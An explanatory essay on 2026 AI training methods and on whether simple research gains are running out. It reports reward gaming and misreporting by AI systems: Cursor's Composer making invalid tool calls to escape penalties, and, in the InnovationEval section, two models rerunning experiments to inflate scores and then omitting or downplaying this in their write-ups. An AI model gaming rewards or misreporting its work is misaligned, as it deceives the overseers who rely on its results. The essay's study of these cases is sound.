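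The merged model beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the specialist's 74.2%. But it closed less than a third of the gap with the specialist on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. So Xiaomi overstates the result when it claims that the method keeps the strongest teacher's performance in every domain.

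DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage in its earlier recipe with on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten specialist models, which the company had trained with fine-tuning and GRPO. DeepSeek compared the models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only for the token the student wrote. In the arithmetic example, the student would learn that "×" was better even though it had written "+". DeepSeek found that grading only the written token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable.

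Nvidia found the opposite in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), where matching more of the teacher's probabilities did consistently worse on some tests of tool use. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. The best version of this method is evidently still unclear.

Nvidia's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters, are the most informative because they include the specialists' scores. The last column shows the share of the gap between the student and the specialist that merging closed.

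| Test | Student after RLVR | After merging | Specialist | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (competition mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
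| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

Merging worked well for tasks with tools but poorly for hard questions that a model answers by reasoning alone. According to Nvidia, this was because the reasoning specialist had been trained on a large set of solutions written by DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the student had not. The student rarely wrote similar solutions, so the specialist could rarely reward them.

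Some of the gains on tool tasks also depended on a brief warm-up before merging, in which Nvidia fine-tuned the student to imitate examples from the specialists' training data. Without this warm-up, merging raised the BrowseComp score only from 31.0 to 33.0 and the GDPval score from 28.9 to 35.3. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

Merging takes little training. For a smaller model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes 30 steps with 512 prompts each and another 40 with 1,024. At one answer per prompt, that is about 56,000 answers, or roughly 1% of the number used to train R1-Zero. But training the specialists takes a lot of compute. Nvidia trained its software engineering specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra with fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on single steps, and then on whole tasks of up to 200 turns. The reasoning specialist's fine-tuning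 data contained 40 billion tokens.

During the short merging run, some of Nemotron 3.5 Super's scores peaked within a few steps and then fell, so Nvidia put the skills that improved quickly in the first stage and the slower ones in the second. For tasks that no specialist covered, Nvidia used a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher, which discouraged the student from changing. The advantage has no lower bound when a teacher gives a token almost no probability. To limit this penalty, Nvidia replaced the teacher's probabilities in the second stage with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student. In the arithmetic example, this would change the advantage of "+" from −2.30 to −0.20.

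Other labs adopted the recipe as quickly as they had adopted R1's. By June 2026, five months after Xiaomi's report, DeepSeek and Nvidia had both published versions of it, and Lambert says the latest GPT models use it too.

### A model as its own teacher

A lab with the best model has no stronger model to use as its teacher. But a model often does better on a second try if it is told what went wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used this in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* to make a model its own teacher.

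The model answers a question and receives feedback f, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. The same model then rereads its original answer with the feedback in view. The advantage of each token is

Aₜ = log( p(aₜ | q, f, a₍<t₎) / p(aₜ | q, a₍<t₎) ).

Training makes a token less likely if the model gives it a lower probability after seeing the feedback. In one example, Qwen3 8B was asked for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote code that counts up to and including n. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its code with this feedback, its predictions changed at only a few tokens, where the mistake was, even though it hadn't been shown the correct code.

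Unlike GRPO, self-distillation can learn from a group of attempts that all failed, because the error messages still show what went wrong. Given feedback such as the failing input and the line that caused a crash, it reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It also matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. It adds little time, because rereading an answer is much faster than writing one.

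The results were more mixed when the environment gave only a pass or fail and the model learned from its own successful attempts. Hübotter and colleagues trained two small models on four sciences and a tool-use task. After five hours of training, self-distillation was ahead of GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons, by about three points on average, but chemistry accounted for about nine-tenths of that gain. In biology, both models did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO.

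*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a student towards a better version of itself doesn't always improve it, and that several forms of self-distillation can settle on a worse policy than necessary. This might happen when a teacher that has seen the solution goes straight to the answer. A student that copies this confidence without knowing the solution may stop checking its work. The paper proposes averaging over the teacher's tokens instead of the student's, which guarantees improvement under certain assumptions.

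Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, used a version of self-distillation to train its model Composer 2.5. When the model made a bad tool call or gave a confusing explanation, the company inserted a short hint at that point in the conversation. It then trained the model without the hint to imitate the model with it. This corrects the specific step that went wrong in a long task, which a single reward for the whole task would hardly identify.

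Self-distillation is about as simple as GRPO and probably needs less compute to reach the same result, at least on tasks with informative feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains grew with model size, which makes sense because larger models are better at using feedback. But their main experiments used 7- or 8-billion-parameter models, so the method's value to a leading lab is uncertain.

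### Learning from users

Simulated environments copy a computer fairly well, but they copy the person using it poorly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains on real use instead. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when the model being trained is the one people have just been using.

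Cursor tested Composer 1.5 with and without these updates on live users. With the updates, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but the company can repeat the process several times a day.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards.

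Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating when real people depend on their work, and that a reward that accurately measures what users want can only improve the model. Such a reward is hard to design, as OpenAI found when it used thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o. Whether code stays in a project is a better signal than a thumbs-up, but most chatbot use leaves no such record.

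Learning from users is a simple idea, but most developers cannot apply it because it requires a popular product, permission to use the data, and a system that can train, test and release a model within hours.

### Forgetting

Every update can make a model slightly worse at something that nobody tests, and the losses can build up. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, even though it was only learning to imitate what it already did.

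The drift probably comes from chance variation in the sampled answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time, but a batch of ten answers happens to contain six yeses. Training on that batch pushes the model towards 60%, so the remaining answers, which came from the original model, no longer exactly match the updated model's behaviour. On-policy distillation from a frozen copy doesn't drift in this way, because the student keeps generating new answers and is always trained to match the same teacher.

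Reinforcement learning seems to preserve a model's existing abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science and tool use, trying dozens of settings. They then tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods had produced the same gain on the new task, scores on these benchmarks were almost unchanged after reinforcement learning but substantially lower after fine-tuning.

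The difference came from how far the model had moved from its starting point. This distance, measured as the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task alone, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

The image experiment also shows why reinforcement learning changes a model less than fine-tuning does. When shown an even digit, the network could answer with any even digit, so "4", "2" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. If it already tended to answer "4", reinforcement learning would strengthen that tendency, while fine-tuning on the label "8" would change it unnecessarily. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore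 comes from training on answers close to the model's own, which on-policy distillation also does.

KL divergence may not fully explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits, but learned the new task more slowly. "Forgets less" here refers to unrelated skills, and models trained with RLVR can still lose rare solutions to problems like the ones they practise on.

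Because reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the original, it is a poor way to teach facts. Suppose a company wants its assistant to know a six-digit door code. A model that has never seen the code would guess it about once in a million attempts, and would get no reward until then. Fine-tuning on one document that contains the code gives it the answer directly. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor therefore trained the model on more code before starting reinforcement learning.

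Thinking Machines tried to get the benefits of both methods. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then used the original model as the teacher in on-policy distillation to restore the fine-tuned model's ability to follow instructions.

| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
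| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of what the model had forgotten and kept the new knowledge. Thinking Machines suggests alternating the two kinds of training so that a model can keep learning after its release. It tested only one round on one small model, but a model updated every five hours would go through about 1,750 rounds a year. In Patel's September 2026 conversation, Millidge named continual learning as one of the problems that could hold AI back for a decade if unsolved.

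## Are simple improvements running out?

On-policy distillation and self-distillation are about as simple as the methods they build on, so researchers were still finding simple improvements in 2026. This doesn't show whether such ideas are getting scarcer, because labs now put far more money, compute and AI assistance into looking for them and could keep finding them even if fewer were left.

### The case for exhaustion

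In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, a forum user argued that progress was about to slow. Grok 4 seemed to the user barely better than its rivals, and its small benchmark gains probably came from training towards the tests. If GPT-5 was similar, that would suggest diminishing returns to both reinforcement learning and compute. Progress could then stay exponential only if researchers kept finding ideas as big as reasoning models. The user considered reasoning models an obvious idea and expected later ideas to be harder to find.

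Some gains also can't happen twice. A lab can turn base models into assistants only once, and a lab that has already moved most of its compute into reinforcement learning can't do so again. Suppose growth in compute raises the effective compute of a lab's models fourfold each year, and reasoning training adds a single tenfold gain. Effective compute grows 40-fold in the year reasoning training arrives. The models keep that gain, but the following year effective compute grows only fourfold unless the lab finds another improvement.

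The weak point of the forum argument is the assumption that an obvious idea is easy to carry out. Researchers spent years trying to make language models reason through reinforcement learning before o1 worked. Other ideas, such as a model that keeps learning on the job after its release, are just as obvious today but still don't work well, and there may be many more like them.

Another forum user thought it was too early to tell. The user estimated that the models of mid-2025 had used about 15 times the compute of the original GPT-4, and that compute might grow by a further factor of 100 to 150 before bottlenecks stopped the growth around 2029. The user expected the effect of RLVR to become clear only in 2026, once labs had enough of the newest hardware.

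Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, raised a different doubt in Patel's September 2026 conversation, when Patel asked what technical reason might explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. O'Neill said the answer depends on how far the current recipe, a Transformer trained with reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He could imagine research staying on its current path, with more of the same reinforcement learning and more environments. Many people assume instead that once an AI is even 0.1% better than every human at AI research, running hundreds of thousands of copies will overcome every other bottleneck.

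If O'Neill's worry is right, improvements to the current recipe could run out while much better learners remain undiscovered. A slowdown would then show that this recipe had little room left to improve, but we could infer little from it about how much progress was possible overall.

### Many small gains

Epoch AI was more optimistic. In August 2025, it expected high returns from reasoning training for at least another year, because labs had room to scale it up and the approach was so new that many of the easy improvements probably remained to be found. It was less sure how many of them would help with tasks unlike mathematics and programming.

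Many small improvements can also add up to a gain as large as the one from reasoning models. Efficiency gains multiply, so 24 separate improvements of 10% each would multiply efficiency by 9.8, which is about what Epoch AI estimated for reasoning. But the gains multiply this way only if the improvements don't overlap, and many do. When Khatri and colleagues removed the refinements in their reinforcement learning recipe one at a time, its performance ceiling hardly changed.

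Ideas can also get harder to find without any visible slowdown. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more work than the one before. A research team of fixed size that finds the first in six months will need nine months for the second and 13.5 for the third. But if the team grows by 50% each time, every doubling will take six months. Someone who sees only the doublings can't tell whether ideas are getting harder to find.

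In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that each new improvement takes more work to discover, and that labs kept up their pace by hiring more people and buying more compute. If she is right, labs can keep up this pace only if their effort keeps growing fast enough.

### How the forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

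| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Models reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
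| Solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters. The FrontierMath forecast, made in August 2025, was for 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% more than three years before then. They had reached 40% by the end of 2025, so the odds of a correct answer rose from 2:3 to about 16:1 in nine months, an increase of more than twentyfold.

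Todd gives two reasons for the misses. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Second, Todd had thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

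The first reason is directly relevant to whether simple improvements are running out. A forecaster who expected the gains from reasoning models to fade would have predicted a return to the slower trend. Todd gave that possibility about half the weight, which was too much. In March 2025, Todd had also predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute, and the software that lets models act as agents would all continue to produce progress through 2028. None of these four sources was new, and all of them have continued to produce progress so far.

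The forum argument doesn't fit events well either. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months later. That is 15 points a year, almost the same as the trend since early 2024. Public accounts of that period describe better environments, more compute and refinements such as merged specialists, but not another idea on the scale of reasoning models. Labs may have kept one to themselves.

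Not everything has beaten expectations. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. Progress has also been slower than in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%.

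A forecast can also fail for reasons unrelated to training methods. Compute kept growing, and models trained heavily on mathematics will do well on a mathematics benchmark. The forecasts are good evidence that progress as a whole continued, but weaker evidence that simple ideas produced it.

### Can AI find the next method?

If AI systems can discover training methods, the supply of ideas no longer depends on how many researchers a lab can hire. Epoch AI tested whether they can with InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The model must invent a post-training method that improves on a strong baseline, and Epoch AI then compares the result with a method that people had recently published and the model had never seen.

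The human method was self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which Hübotter and colleagues use a model as its own teacher. It is a fair test of whether simple improvements are easy to find, because it fits in a line or two and builds on GRPO, which was part of both models' knowledge.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

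Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A generous reading would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower, and the 15% figure compares scores after similar amounts of time. Sol also seems to have got its gain by copying methods it had already learned. In the original paper, SDPO beat GRPO by 7.6 points on LiveCodeBench, and 15% of that would be about one point.

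Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs many times, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If chance moves a score by about one point either way (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will on average look 1.5 points better than the method really is. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left out its reruns.

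Knowing about SDPO helped less than one might expect. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

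This is only one task, and a demanding one, because SDPO is a published success and many human research projects with the same budget would produce nothing worth publishing. Nobody has reported how often a good human team would pass the test. Still, two of the strongest models of mid-2026 failed to find a simple method that people had found, which is some evidence against the view that simple methods are easy to find.

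A July 2026 study found similar weaknesses when it gave two agents research questions that experts had already worked on but not yet published. R&D World reports that the experts rejected the agents' work outright, while one agent's reviews of its own paper were mostly "weak reject". The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their reviewing tools. Each had $3,000 to spend and used less than half. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

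### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published a month after InnovationEval, seems to suggest the opposite. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

The main public measurement of the pace of progress is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress has sped up even though the earlier period included the arrival of reasoning models, the best-known simple improvement.

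The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations. The public therefore can't tell whether the gains came from a few simple methods, hundreds of small ones, or something else.

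*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights another of METR's conclusions, that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This is the most direct published evidence against the view that simple improvements are running out, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely, such as Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

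Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so on a logarithmic scale the two are added together. If each supplies one unit of growth a year, raising the total from two units to four without extra growth in compute requires three units from better methods, so research has to go three times as fast.

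Research needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so if experiment compute is fixed, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the speed then takes nine times as much labour. Her range for this increase in labour is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

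Most of that tenfold increase makes up for compute that isn't growing any faster. Only the last adjustment comes from ideas getting harder to find, and Cotra assumes that effect instead of measuring it. But her model does show how ideas could be running out without slowing progress for a while. AI's help would have to keep growing to hold the new pace, or progress would slow again.

### Inventing and refining

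InnovationEval and METR's assessment conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a method on its own, while METR's assessment measures how fast a company improves with thousands of people and models working together. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code, preparing data and tuning settings, even if people still supply the main ideas. Anthropic also has internal models that outsiders can't test, and it can run them with far more compute than Epoch AI had.

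The companies' own accounts support this division of labour. Anthropic says, according to The Decoder, that Claude can now handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose set of instructions. If most progress comes from many small gains, this kind of help could matter more than a single original idea.

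It may also run into limits sooner. In Patel's September conversation, Schulman said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because the work stalls wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself. He also described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb about a month later.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was similarly cautious that month in Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026). He thought the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published weren't strong evidence that progress would soon start to sustain itself. The most striking was that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's programming agent, was doubling every month, but some of them may have switched to it from ChatGPT. METR's assessment came out six weeks later and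 is stronger evidence than anything Denain discussed, though it covers only one company.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

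Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the same standards as people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That score isn't directly comparable with 94% on FrontierMath, but it is a reason not to infer from the mathematics score that models can do nearly all research work too.

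Simple methods could therefore be running out for some tasks and not for others. In mathematics, models may have little left to gain on existing tests because their scores are already near the maximum, but open problems still leave plenty of room for improvement. For open-ended work, nobody has a reliable reward that is easy to produce, and finding one might help more than any further fix to GRPO.

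AI research falls in between. Researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a score, so the work is partly checkable. But each attempt may take thousands of GPU hours, scores vary by chance, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Sol and Fable 5 had a clear score to improve in InnovationEval, but they used its noise to produce false gains.

Dwarkesh Patel has come to think these difficulties won't hold AI back for long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, because of its progress on verifiable tasks and what that implies for AI research. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

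Many readers objected. One wrote that people who use AI in their jobs all day aren't seeing anything like this. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he had been arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. His change of mind therefore depends on AI research being closer to mathematics than to an ordinary job, not on AI already being able to do most office work. InnovationEval is some evidence against the comparison with mathematics, at least for the models of mid-2026.

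Researchers who expect slower progress have also changed their forecasts. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. They disagreed less than Patel had expected. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.
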